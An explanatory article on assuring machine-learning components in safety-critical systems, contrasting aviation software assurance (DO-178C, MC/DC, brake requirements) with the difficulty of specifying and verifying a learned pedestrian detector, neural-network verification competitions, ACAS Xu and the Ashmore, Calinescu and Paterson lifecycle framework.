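# Assuring machine-learning components in safety-critical systems: specification, operating domain and residual risk

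## What assurance is and how conventional safety-critical software gets it

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or badly damage property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, car brakes, radiation therapy machines and nuclear reactor shutdown systems. Before such a system enters service, its makers need good grounds for believing it is safe enough, and they usually have to show those grounds to a regulator. Engineers call this work assurance. In recent years manufacturers have begun to build machine-learning components into these systems, usually for perception tasks such as finding pedestrians in a camera image. The input-output behaviour of these components comes from fitting a model to data rather than from code a programmer writes. Safety engineers developed their methods for software that people write line by line, so explaining how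 to assure a learned component has to begin with how those methods work on ordinary code.

The methods have a good record. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the fatality risk of commercial jet travel in 2022 as 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. Pilots, maintenance crews and air traffic controllers also contribute to this safety, but airliners have depended on software for decades, and the figure includes any fatal accidents that software caused.

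### Assurance, verification, validation and the safety case

No system is free of risk. The National Academies committee treats risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and calls a system safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates in that setting. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system or component is safe enough for its intended use. Aviation regulators also use the narrower term "development assurance". *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on certifying the systems of large aircraft, uses it to mean the planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that engineers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation.

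Verification and validation supply most of the evidence. Verification checks a product against its requirements. *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, by Alwyn Goodloe of NASA, defines this precisely for software. Let ψ describe the starting conditions and φ what the system must achieve. A system S is correct if, whenever ψ holds and S runs, S finishes in a state where φ holds. Validation checks φ itself, asking whether the requirements are complete and whether a system that met all of them would do what people need. A program can pass verification and still be dangerous if φ is wrong.

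A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, divides such an argument into a conclusion, the premises that support it, the reason those premises suffice, the context that fixes the meaning of the terms, and the assumptions accepted without argument. In one of its examples, the conclusion that a design has eliminated all identified hazards may rest on the assumption that the engineers identified all credible ones. The study also sensibly removes the words "compelling, comprehensible and valid" from a common definition of the safety case, because a safety case can be a bad one.

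Not every industry requires a written safety case. Civil aviation uses DO-178C, a guidance document for airborne software from the standards body RTCA, which lists objectives that developers must meet but leaves the argument for them mostly unstated. Holloway and Graydon reconstructed that argument, and their work makes it easier to see what each step below contributes.

### One braking requirement, from hazard to test

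Airliner wheel brakes are a convenient example because SAE International, an engineering standards body, has published a worked safety assessment of such a system.

Hazard analysis comes first. The current aviation guideline, SAE's ARP4761A of December 2023, starts from the functions of the whole aircraft. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes how analysts identify the ways each function can fail, classify the severity of each failure, and pass the resulting safety objectives to the engineers who assess the architecture. For the function "slow the aircraft on the ground", one failure is braking without a command. Its severity depends on when it happens. Once the aircraft passes a speed called V1 during the take-off run, the crew can no longer count on stopping within the runway and must continue the take-off. If all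 the wheels brake after V1, the aircraft may be unable either to take off or to stop within the runway, and analysts would class that failure as catastrophic.

The FAA sets a maximum probability for each class of severity. The last column below adds the software level that normally goes with each class.

| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Usual software level |
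|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | Order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | Order of 10⁻³ or less | D |
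| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

Car makers do the same kind of analysis. Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, listed 23 functions of a car's brakes and applied seven guidewords to each, including "loss of function", "more than intended" and "incorrect direction". For the antilock function, "incorrect direction" means that the system raises the brake pressure when it should lower it. They identified 171 malfunctions, 159 of which could lead to a hazard for the vehicle. Using this and two other methods of analysis, they derived eight top-level safety goals and 198 functional safety requirements. They caution that their list of malfunctions is not exhaustive, since it depends on how the system is defined and on the analyst's judgement.

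Severity also sets the integrity level, the grade of rigour that developers must apply. In aviation, this is the development assurance level, which runs from A, the strictest, to E, for which DO-178C has no objectives. The general industrial standard IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. The FAA still accepts exhaustive testing and direct inspection for a simple device. For a complex or highly integrated system, engineers may be unable to determine all the states it can enter, or there may be too many tests to run, so assurance must also come from a disciplined development process. The FAA expects more discipline in that process when the possible outcome is more severe.

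Next the engineers write system requirements. Leveson, in *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements*, quotes one for this hazard: the probability of inadvertent braking of all wheels after V1 shall be less than 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight. For a five-hour flight, that equals the FAA's 10⁻⁹ per hour. Whatever the calculated probability, no single failure may lead to a catastrophic condition, so the system cannot rely on a single brake computer. Other requirements concern individual wheels. One in the SAE example, "never inadvertent braking of wheel X without locking", rules out a brake that drags on a wheel without a command, even too weakly to stop it turning. *Being correct is not enough* (2021) restates this requirement as a formula in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must hold at every moment, using quantities such as hydraulic supply, pedal position, ground speed and braking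 force. The requirement can be stated this precisely because every term in it corresponds to something an instrument can measure.

The engineers then allocate part of the job to software. For example, they might require the program to command zero pressure at every wheel when no pilot is pressing a brake pedal and automatic braking is inactive. Reviewers check that this requirement complies with the system requirement above it, has a recorded link to it, and is accurate and consistent with the other software requirements. Some software requirements have no parent because they come from the programmers' own design decisions. Under DO-178C, the developers must report these "derived" requirements to the people responsible for system safety, who can judge whether they introduce a new hazard. From level C upwards, developers also write low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer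 to code from directly.

Suppose the code contains a decision to command brake pressure if the wheel is not skidding and either the pedal is pressed or automatic braking is active. Test engineers write their tests from the requirements, not the code. One test sets both braking inputs to "off" and checks that the commanded pressure is zero. Others check robustness, for example by sending a pedal signal outside its valid range. The tests must also show that the program works on the computer the aircraft will use.

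Structural coverage measures how much of the code those tests have exercised. At level C they must execute every statement, and at level B every decision must also come out both ways. Level A demands modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. As Goodloe lists its elements, tests must reach every entry and exit point, drive every decision to every outcome and give every condition within a decision each of its values. The full criterion adds that each condition must be seen to change the outcome on its own. The braking decision has three conditions and therefore eight combinations of inputs, but four tests are enough:

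- Pedal pressed, nothing else: the program commands pressure.
- No input at all: no pressure. Compared with the first test, only the pedal has changed.
- Automatic braking only: pressure. Compared with the second, only the automatic input has changed.
- Pedal pressed while the wheel skids: no pressure. Compared with the first, only the skid signal has changed.

Coverage is most useful when it reveals code that the tests never ran. If the tests for all the requirements pass but one branch of the program never runs, a test or a requirement may be missing. The branch may also be left over from a maintenance routine that applies the brakes in the hangar, and that sort of code could brake the wheels on take-off.

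All of these steps include review, and at levels A and B someone other than the author must do part of the checking. Holloway and Graydon separate the argument about the software from a second argument about whether to trust the evidence. The second argument covers planning, quality assurance, checks on the tests themselves, and version control, since even a perfect test report is weak evidence if it describes an earlier version of the program.

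### What the chain establishes

At the end of this process, an inspector can trace any line of the brake code to a requirement, and from there to the hazard or design decision behind it. Every requirement has a test, so the inspector can also trace a hazard forward to test results. This traceability gives strong grounds for believing that the program does what its requirements state and little else.

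Level A describes how carefully people developed the software, not how likely it is to fail. Engineers calculate figures such as 5 × 10⁻⁹ from the failure rates of valves, sensors and power supplies, which wear out and break at rates that can be estimated from experience. A programming mistake, by contrast, is present from the first flight and takes effect whenever the inputs trigger it. The FAA therefore distinguishes errors from failures, and controls errors in requirements, design and code through the rigour of development. DO-178C warns against reading a software level as a failure rate, and testing alone could not practically demonstrate a rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour.

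The chain also depends on the high-level requirements being right. Holloway and Graydon point out that software can satisfy them perfectly and still fail to perform its intended function if they misstate what the system needs. Suppose a brake requirement treats a spinning wheel as proof that the aircraft has landed. On a flooded runway the wheels may slide without spinning, and correct code will then withhold the brakes when the aircraft needs them. Leveson makes a similar but broader complaint that the traditional approach treats safety as a matter of preventing failures, whereas in the brake example every component works as specified.

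Holloway and Graydon searched DO-178C and its supporting documents for the reasons why meeting a given set of objectives should be sufficient, and in many places found none. Much of the confidence in the method therefore comes from the safety record of the aircraft built with it, and that record covers a particular kind of software.

### How engineers make a machine-learning component

Suppose a small driverless shuttle carries passengers around a town centre at low speed. A pedestrian detector, which is a machine-learning component, processes images from a forward-facing camera behind the windscreen. It draws a box around every person it finds and gives each box a score for how strongly the image supports the finding. Conventional software slows or stops the shuttle when a box lies in or near its path. The detector can miss a person or report one who is not there. A false report can make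 the shuttle brake unnecessarily and throw a standing passenger to the floor.

Engineers collect training data, here many thousands of street images, rather than writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. People mark the pedestrians in each image, and these marks are called labels. The engineers also choose a model, typically a neural network, which is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. With its parameters at their starting values, the model draws boxes more or less at random.

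Training then adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss function, a single number for how wrong the model's outputs are on the training data. For n images x₁ to xₙ with labels y₁ to yₙ, and a model f with parameters θ, the usual form is an average:

L(θ) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ)]

Here ℓ is the penalty for one image. For a detector, it grows with each missed pedestrian, each lamp post mistaken for a person and each misplaced box. An optimisation algorithm computes a small change to the parameters that would lower L, makes it, and repeats this step many times. Engineers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the size of each step, before training begins. According to the National Academies, training rarely brings the loss to zero.

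A low loss on the training data is also not the aim. The shuttle will never meet those exact images again, and a model could in principle score well by memorising them. The aim is generalisation, which means giving the right output for inputs that were not in the training data. To estimate it, engineers keep some labelled images apart from training and run the finished model on them. These are the verification data. If the detector finds 970 of the 1,000 pedestrians in them, the engineers have an estimate of 97 per cent for images of that sort. The estimate holds only while the verification data stay separate, because a team that keeps adjusting its model until the score improves has in effect begun to train on them. (Machine-learning practitioners call such data a test set. Their "validation set" is a third portion, for choosing hyperparameters, and has nothing to do with validation in the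 safety engineer's sense.)

The qualification "of that sort" matters because of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system meets in use and those represented in its training data. If the engineers photographed the town between May and September, the shuttle's first winter will bring low sun, dark coats, umbrellas and snow on the lens. The shift may do no harm, since a detector can cope with many changes absent from its training data. But if the verification images also date from the summer, the 97 per cent measures summer performance, and the engineers would need winter images to know how the detector does in January.

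## Why a learned component cannot be checked against a full specification

Engineers could verify the brake software because its requirements were written in terms that instruments can measure. The usual argument that a learned component cannot pass the same check consists of four claims:

- Engineers turn to machine learning for tasks whose rule nobody can write down.
- The data therefore take the place of the requirements.
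- No reviewer can read the learned parameters or trace them to a requirement.
- Tests can cover only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and nobody can reliably sort those inputs into classes that behave alike.

All four claims describe the shuttle's pedestrian detector fairly well. They are less reliable for machine learning in general, and most of them are false for at least one learned system in aviation.

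### Trying to specify a pedestrian

Goodloe calls a specification actionable when it states precisely which outputs must follow from which inputs. He observes that people often recommend machine learning for tasks where they have no such specification. He notes that someone building a bird classifier may have gigabytes of pictures and still be unable to specify a hummingbird.

For the shuttle, a first attempt might read, "The detector shall draw a box around every pedestrian within 30 metres", where a pedestrian is a person travelling on foot. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) gives the example of a person walking astride a bicycle, who could count as a pedestrian or a cyclist. The definition also leaves out wheelchair users, a child in a pushchair and anyone who has fallen over in the road. Engineers could widen it to "any person outside a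 motor vehicle", which would include the person astride the bicycle but also every cyclist riding at full speed. They would still have to decide whether it includes a worker standing waist-deep in a manhole or a driver leaning out of a car door.

A patient committee could settle all of these cases. Some of the answers hardly matter for braking, since the shuttle should not hit cyclists either, but software that predicts where a person will move next does need to distinguish cyclists from pedestrians.

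The detector receives a grid of brightness values, and an engineer cannot use a definition worded in terms of people, feet or bicycles to determine which grids contain a person. A pedestrian may appear as a tall dark patch of 2,000 pixels or as a strip of sleeve beside a parked van. A mannequin in a shop window may produce nearly the same values as a customer in the doorway. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) describes "pedestrian" as an emergent phenomenon from the perspective of pixel values, meaning that the concept belongs to a different level of description and cannot easily be derived from the pixels. If an engineer could write the definition in terms of pixels, that definition would itself be a detector, and there would be no need to train one.

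Engineers sometimes consider a learned component for a task they already have a rule for, only to do it more efficiently. Goodloe mentions aircraft fuel management, where a learned component might do the job of a conventional program with much less computing.

### Data in place of requirements

The shuttle's engineers have a collection of labelled images instead of a rule. Ashmore and colleagues write that such data "encode the requirements" for the model. Each labelled image covers only one situation, unlike a written requirement about brake pressure, which covers an unlimited number. The National Academies committee concludes that a specification made of data will always be incomplete, because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that the output for an input between two training examples should lie between their labels.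 The committee warns that some algorithms have inherent difficulty meeting this assumption.

A set of examples can also fit more than one rule. The committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. If most of the bear pictures contained snow, the system could label most of them correctly by detecting either the bear or the snow. A pedestrian detector could similarly rely on kerbs and zebra crossings, and then do badly at detecting someone who steps out between parked cars.

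Mistakes in the labels become mistakes in the specification. If one person labels someone walking astride a bicycle as a pedestrian and another labels a similar figure as a cyclist, the data contain two contradictory requirements, which are hard to find among many thousands of images. Ashmore and colleagues list preventing and resolving such discrepancies as an open problem.

Defenders of machine learning can fairly reply that conventional requirements are incomplete too. The brake that stays off on a flooded runway fails because of a bad requirement. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* uses the term "semantic gap" for the distance between what people intend a system to do and what they have specified, and this definition isn't specific to machine learning. Any version of the argument that assumes ordinary software has a complete specification is therefore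 wrong.

A narrower difference remains between conventional software and a learned detector. Even when a brake requirement is wrong, reviewers can criticise its text and still establish whether the code does what it states. After an incident, engineers can correct the requirement, change a few lines and show that the rest of the program is unchanged. If the detector misses a wheelchair user, they add images and retrain it, which can change its output for any image, including ones the old model handled well.

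Performance requirements are more useful than a collection of images alone because they give the team a criterion for rejecting a model. For example, the engineers might require the detector to find at least 99.9 per cent of people within 30 metres in daylight. They can measure that rate on verification data, and the National Academies committee expects verification of large vision models to rely on this kind of testing.

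But a rate doesn't specify which people the detector may miss. Suppose one person in 2,000 in the verification data uses a wheelchair. A detector that misses every wheelchair user and nobody else finds 99.95 per cent of people and passes. The team can set separate rates for groups such as wheelchair users, children and people in dark clothing, but only if somebody has thought to list them. To set any rate, the team must also describe the conditions and how often they occur.

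Goodloe suggests moving some of the precise specification to other parts of the system. For example, a simple program can check during operation that a learned autopilot stays inside a mapped boundary, whereas nobody can check during operation that a classifier has correctly recognised a Persian cat. His longer-term hope is topological data analysis, which is still basic research. It looks for geometric properties of a data set that a correct network ought to respect.

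### Parameters without a parent requirement

An inspector can trace each line of the brake program to a requirement. The detector's behaviour depends on parameters that training adjusted all together, so no single requirement or image accounts for the value of any one of them. Ashmore and colleagues note that the machine-learning workflow has no formal, traceable breakdown of high-level requirements into lower-level ones. They argue that this makes an independent review of the requirements even more important than in ordinary software.

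Some traceability remains, because the team can record which data, training program and hyperparameters produced the model now running in the shuttle. An inspector can use those records to establish where a parameter came from, but not what it is for.

Explainability researchers try to make networks easier to interpret. Goodloe accepts that seeing how a network works internally helps developers find out why it performs badly. He doubts that it helps much with assurance, where the inspector needs grounds for believing that the network has no unwanted behaviour left.

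### Choosing tests from 2^524,288 images

Suppose the detector takes grey images of 256 by 256 pixels, with eight bits of brightness per pixel. Each image then has 524,288 bits, so there are 2^524,288 possible images, a number with 157,827 digits. Most of them look like television static, and no street camera will ever produce them. The images that a camera could produce form a far smaller set, but nobody can specify exactly which images belong to it.

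Ordinary software, like the detector, can have too many possible inputs to test them all. A routine that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need about 10²² years to try them. Testers therefore sort inputs into classes. Suppose the brake requirements treat any pedal position above 5 per cent as pressed. The required result is then the same at 6, 40 and 90 per cent, and a reviewer can see that the code only compares the position with 5. These two independent facts let testers use one value to represent the whole class and concentrate on the values around 5, where a programming error would show.

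Neither reason applies to the detector. No requirement defines in terms of pixels which images show a person in a dark coat standing 15 metres away at dusk. The program also does not process all those images in the same way. The most common kind of artificial neuron, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and outputs the sum if it is positive (on) and zero otherwise (off). A network of these neurons applies a different linear formula for each combination of neurons that are on and off. A network with only 300 neurons, far fewer than any practical image detector has, could have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

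Sorting the images into classes by eye is unreliable. Networks can be sensitive to changes in an image that a person would not notice, and attackers can construct such changes. Two images that any tester would put in the same class may therefore produce different outputs. A pass on one is still some evidence that the network will pass on the other, since networks usually generalise across similar images, but it is weaker evidence than the pedal test provides.

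### Code coverage and neuron coverage

Structural coverage, the safeguard against unspecified behaviour in conventional software, provides almost no assurance for a neural network. The program runs the same few lines for every neuron to multiply, add and compare with zero. A single image executes all of these lines and usually takes both branches of the comparison, since some neurons come out positive and others do not. Ashmore and colleagues note that high branch coverage of this code reveals little, if anything, about the trained network. Any unwanted behaviour the network has learned is in its parameters, so there is no unexecuted branch for coverage analysis to find.

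The weakness matters more when a failure would be more serious. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) cite work that fits a few learned components, including a runway-sign classifier, into the conventional aviation process up to level C. They consider the standard methods insufficient above that level.

Researchers have looked for a measure that fits networks better. In 2017 the developers of DeepXplore, a testing tool, introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. High coverage can be easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs brought coverage close to 100 per cent, and reports that testing still finds new corner-case behaviour after coverage is complete.

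Studies that compared coverage with real faults have mostly been discouraging. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the finding in its title. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) correlated several coverage criteria with the number of faults that test sets revealed. One of the newer criteria, which measures how far a test's neuron outputs lie from those of the training data, had no statistically significant correlation with faults in any data set or model. Its results support earlier work that questioned coverage as a guide to testing networks.

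*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) proposed a more refined criterion that measures how widely neuron outputs spread and how they vary together, without using a threshold. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, showed that the score can fall when testers add tests. If two tests give a neuron the outputs 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests with outputs 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. To avoid this, the criterion's proposers counted a test only if it raised the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests, by up to 10.42 per cent in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The score also has no maximum, so a team cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

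Kim and colleagues report that input domain coverage, which measures combinations of features in the test images rather than anything about the neurons, correlates strongly with fault detection. But nobody has established how much coverage a network needs to count as adequately tested, whereas engineers have such a threshold in MC/DC at level A.

### Proofs around a single image

Formal verification replaces sampling with mathematical proof. It needs a precisely stated property, and the one that researchers use most for image networks is local robustness. For a network N and a particular image x₀, Goodloe gives it as:

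for every x, if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ, then N(x) = N(x₀)

The formula means that no image within distance δ of x₀ is classified differently from x₀. The distance is usually the largest change to any one pixel. If each pixel of a 256 by 256 image can change by up to two brightness levels in either direction, the formula covers up to 5^65,536 images, and a single proof would cover them all.

Many proof tools track the range of values each neuron can take. Suppose an input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two neurons each pass it on unchanged, and the output is the first neuron minus the second, plus 0.1. The output is always 0.1, but a tool that tracks only each neuron's range must allow the difference to be anything from −0.2 to 0.2, so it cannot prove that the output is positive. If it divides the input range into four pieces of width 0.05 and treats them separately, it can prove that the output is at least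 0.05 in each. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Four pieces for each of five inputs make 1,024 combinations, but no computer could check every combination of four pieces for each of 65,536 pixels. Tools for larger networks use tighter bounds and split on neurons instead of inputs, and they still run out of time on hard cases.

A finished proof covers only the neighbourhood of one image, x₀, and shows only that the output stays the same there. A detector that misses the pedestrian in x₀ and in every nearby image still satisfies the formula.

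Pixel distance also does not measure the effects of weather. If fog with a brightness of 200 replaces half the light from a dark coat with a brightness of 40, the coat's pixels rise to 120. That is a change of 80 levels, while proofs commonly allow eight or fewer. A proof that allowed every pixel to change independently by 80 levels would have to cover images in which the pedestrian had disappeared. Rain on the lens or a small turn of the camera also changes many pixels by large amounts, in patterns that pixel distance does not describe. Ashmore and colleagues conclude that a region around a point gives little indication of which real-world changes a system can tolerate.

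Some researchers first describe how inputs change in the real world, then prove that the classifier is robust to those changes. One approach uses a second network to generate distorted images for the classifier, so that the proof covers a range of distortions. How well the proof applies to real distortions depends on how accurately the generator reproduces them.

An annual competition shows what the tools can do. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported eight teams and 25 sets of problems. By July 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 sets, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample.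 Its results on four sets of image problems were uneven:

| Network | Permitted change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Object detector, cut down to 52 × 52 colour images | Small changes to the pixels | 66 of 72 proved |
| Three traffic-sign classifiers, images up to 64 × 64 | Limits on each pixel from 1 to 15 | None of 45 proved, 36 refuted |
| Classifiers of indoor objects | Tiny camera movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre | 93 of 100 proved, 6 refuted |
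| VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | From one pixel to the whole image | 18 of 18 proved |

The National Academies committee wrote that these methods do not scale to large networks. The VGG16 results qualify that judgement, but there are only 18 of them and some allow only one pixel to change. The object detector is the most similar to the shuttle's, but its proposers had replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one to simplify verification. Two of the three traffic-sign networks classify more than 95 per cent of German test signs correctly, but no tool proved any of them robust around any of the chosen images.

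Training a network to be easier to verify reduces its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe recent networks trained this way for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. For changes of up to two brightness levels per pixel, one network classified 83.5 per cent of the test images correctly and was proven robust on 66.0 per cent. For changes of up to eight levels, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

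The proof tools have bugs themselves. Eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong answer or a counterexample that did not hold up, and the organisers eventually want tools to supply proofs that others can check. The tools are improving quickly. Two researchers used an AI coding agent to build the runner-up in two months. Faster tools will let proofs cover larger networks and neighbourhoods, but they will not provide a mathematical definition of "pedestrian" to check a network against.

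### A learned system that has a specification

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, uses another aircraft's position, heading and speed to select one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers calculate the best advisory for each combination of conditions in advance and store the results in a lookup table. Christensen and colleagues put the raw table at hundreds of gigabytes. A heavily reduced version still exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that approximate it and together take up about 3 megabytes.

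Here the table is the specification, and engineers can check the networks against it. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. Researchers wrote ten formal properties that the networks should have, which give 186 problems across the 45 networks. The first attempts at proof took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 problems, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The property held in 139 of them and failed in 47.

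When a network has few inputs, engineers can check every case. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) rounds the inputs to a grid before they reach the network, then tries every grid point. With five inputs and, say, 50 values for each, the grid has 312.5 million points, which one computer can easily check.

Christensen and colleagues also used exhaustive checking to correct the network. They worked with two simplified open-source systems, one for horizontal and one for vertical manoeuvres. They ran networks on every grid point and stored the points with wrong advisories in a small extra table, which the system consults first during flight. The best designs reproduced at least 97 per cent of the original table before correction and all of it afterwards. Together, the network and extra table were almost a thousand times smaller than the original table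 for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. The guarantee covers only the grid points, not the continuous values between them. The full systems also have a state space up to 10,000 times larger.

Showing that a network agrees with a table does not show that it is safe in flight. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that most proofs cover only the network, although the system is meant to prevent collisions over a whole encounter. They analysed the network together with the moving aircraft and found encounters that ended in collision. Proofs that cover only the software have the same limitation in conventional systems.

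ACAS Xu is therefore a counterexample to the argument as a general claim about machine learning. Its designers had a rule, so the data only sampled an existing specification, and the small number of inputs makes exhaustive checking feasible. The claim about traceability still holds, since nobody can interpret the parameters of the 45 networks either. But the lack of traceability matters less here, because a reviewer who can compare every output with the table has less need to understand how the network produces it.

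The claims about data, traceability and testing all hold for the pedestrian detector, provided that nobody takes them to mean that ordinary requirements are complete. Nobody can write down a rule for how the detector should behave on each image, but the team can verify whether it meets required detection rates. Goodloe advises engineers to concentrate on building systems for which they have actionable specifications. The shuttle's engineers cannot follow this advice for the detector, because they turned to machine learning when they had no conventional program that could find people in a camera image.

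## The lifecycle argument of Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson

Engineers who cannot check the pedestrian detector against a complete specification can still examine how they made it. They can collect evidence from the images, the training runs, the tests and the way the shuttle uses the detector's output. Rob Ashmore, of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and Radu Calinescu and Colin Paterson, of the University of York, built their 2019 survey on this idea. They searched more than two decades of machine-learning research for methods that could supply such evidence, and recorded where no adequate method existed.

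Aviation regulators also rely on a disciplined process for complex software, but they have traceability and a long safety record to support it. A learned component has neither, so its assurance depends more on the evidence from each stage.

Ashmore and colleagues divide a component's life into four stages and list the properties, or "desiderata", that each stage's output should have, 14 in all.

| Stage | Main inputs | Outputs | Desiderata |
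|---|---|---|---|
| Data management | Requirements for the model | Training data and separate verification data | Relevant, complete, balanced, accurate |
| Model learning | Training data | A trained model and a report of where it performs badly | Performant, robust, reusable, interpretable |
| Model verification | Trained model and verification data | A verified model and the verification result | Comprehensive, contextually relevant, comprehensible |
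| Model deployment | Verified model and its evidence | The model at work inside a system | Fit-for-purpose, tolerated, adaptable |

Teams usually go through the lifecycle more than once. If the detector fails on verification images of people in the rain, the engineers return to an earlier stage to collect more such images or change the training.

### Data management

Data are relevant if they match what the component should do in the place where it will work. German road signs are not relevant to a system for British roads. Photographs taken from the pavement would be of doubtful relevance to the shuttle, whose camera is behind a windscreen. Data leakage, which occurs when the training data contain information that the system will not have in use, can also reduce relevance. If the engineers hired actors to cross the road on two days, and the camera printed the date in the corner of each picture,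 the detector could learn to identify pedestrians from the date.

Completeness is how well the data cover the operating conditions and their combinations. The shuttle's engineers might have many images of rain and many of darkness but none of a rainy night. Ashmore and colleagues consider completeness separately for ordinary operation, failures elsewhere in the system, and attacks. They also suggest searching the data for large empty regions, so that the system can recognise an input from a region where the model had no training data.

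Balance concerns the proportions of different cases in the data set. If 98 per cent of the images show empty streets, a detector that never reports anyone is right 98 per cent of the time. Engineers can correct this by adding images of people or removing some images of empty streets. But the corrected data no longer reflect how often people appear in the town, so an overall error rate measured on them does not estimate the rate in service.

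Accuracy covers labels, sensors and the software that handles the data. If an update to the labelling tool shifted every bounding box by ten pixels, all later labels would be wrong in the same way.

### Model learning

A model is performant if it scores well on measures that matter for its use. Ashmore and colleagues complain that simple scores are so easy to produce that people report them without explaining their relevance to the operating conditions. For example, if the shuttle's detector uses a lower score threshold for counting a box as a person, it finds more pedestrians but causes more needless braking. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this trade-off.

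A robust model still performs well on inputs that differ from its training data. One way to make the detector more robust is to erase random patches of the training images, so that it cannot rely on any single part of the body. This might help it detect someone whose legs are hidden behind a parked van.

Reusability means that engineers can use a model, or part of it, in another system. The shuttle team could start from a network trained on images from cars and save weeks of computing. Reusability is less connected to safety than the other desiderata, since being usable in another town does not make a detector safer in this one. Ashmore and colleagues warn that reuse can carry faults into the new system.

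Interpretability is how well people can analyse why a model gave an output. Local methods explain one decision, for example by highlighting the pixels that led the detector to mistake a lamp post for a person. Global methods would explain the whole model, including its behaviour on images nobody has yet tried.

### Model verification

Verification is comprehensive if it covers every requirement, every operating condition and the desiderata of the earlier stages. An independent team should look for misunderstandings as well as wrong outputs. It might find, for example, that the loss function penalised missing a person 60 metres away as heavily as missing one directly in front of the shuttle.

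Contextually relevant tests vary conditions that matter on the street. Ashmore and colleagues consider a change in the weather more meaningful for a car than a change in image contrast. The tools DeepTest and DeepRoad add effects such as fog to driving images and check whether the model's output stays the same. The shuttle's testers could do the same without labelling each altered image, because the model should still detect a pedestrian after light fog is added.

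The people who will act on the results should also be able to understand them. If the team learns that the detector misses people in dark coats beside the bus shelter at dusk, they know which images to collect. A failed robustness proof may give them only an altered image, with no indication of what to change.

### Model deployment

A model is fit for purpose only within a particular system. The same detector may be adequate for a shuttle at 15 kilometres per hour and inadequate for a car at 50, because the car must detect people from much further away. Running the model on a computer that stores numbers less precisely than the training computer can also change its scores. Ashmore and colleagues want the system to record at least the model's inputs, so that investigators can reconstruct its behaviour after an accident.

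The second deployment desideratum, tolerated, means that the rest of the system can cope with an occasional wrong output, perhaps with the help of a monitor or a second model. Adaptability concerns updates. The operator could update a shuttle while it is parked with the brake on, the doors locked and nobody aboard. In a large fleet, the operator might update a few vehicles first to see the effect, but would then have to keep track of vehicles with different detectors on the same streets.

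### The 35 open challenges

Ashmore and colleagues identify 35 open challenges: 11 in data management, 10 in model learning, 8 in verification and 6 in deployment. At least 11 concern how the model relates to its operating context. These include measuring whether data cover the operational domain, choosing performance measures that reflect it, mapping requirements to model features, and detecting distribution shift in time. Half of the model-learning challenges are of this kind. Only a few concern the training process, such as how hyperparameters affect performance.

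The imbalance partly reflects what researchers had studied. Many used the same public data sets, which, according to the survey, may have drawn attention away from data collection and labelling. Very few manufacturers had large fleets in service, and only two of the deployment methods in the survey help with updates. The tally does not rank the challenges by difficulty, though. Completeness across the operational domain may be harder to establish than several of the other challenges combined.

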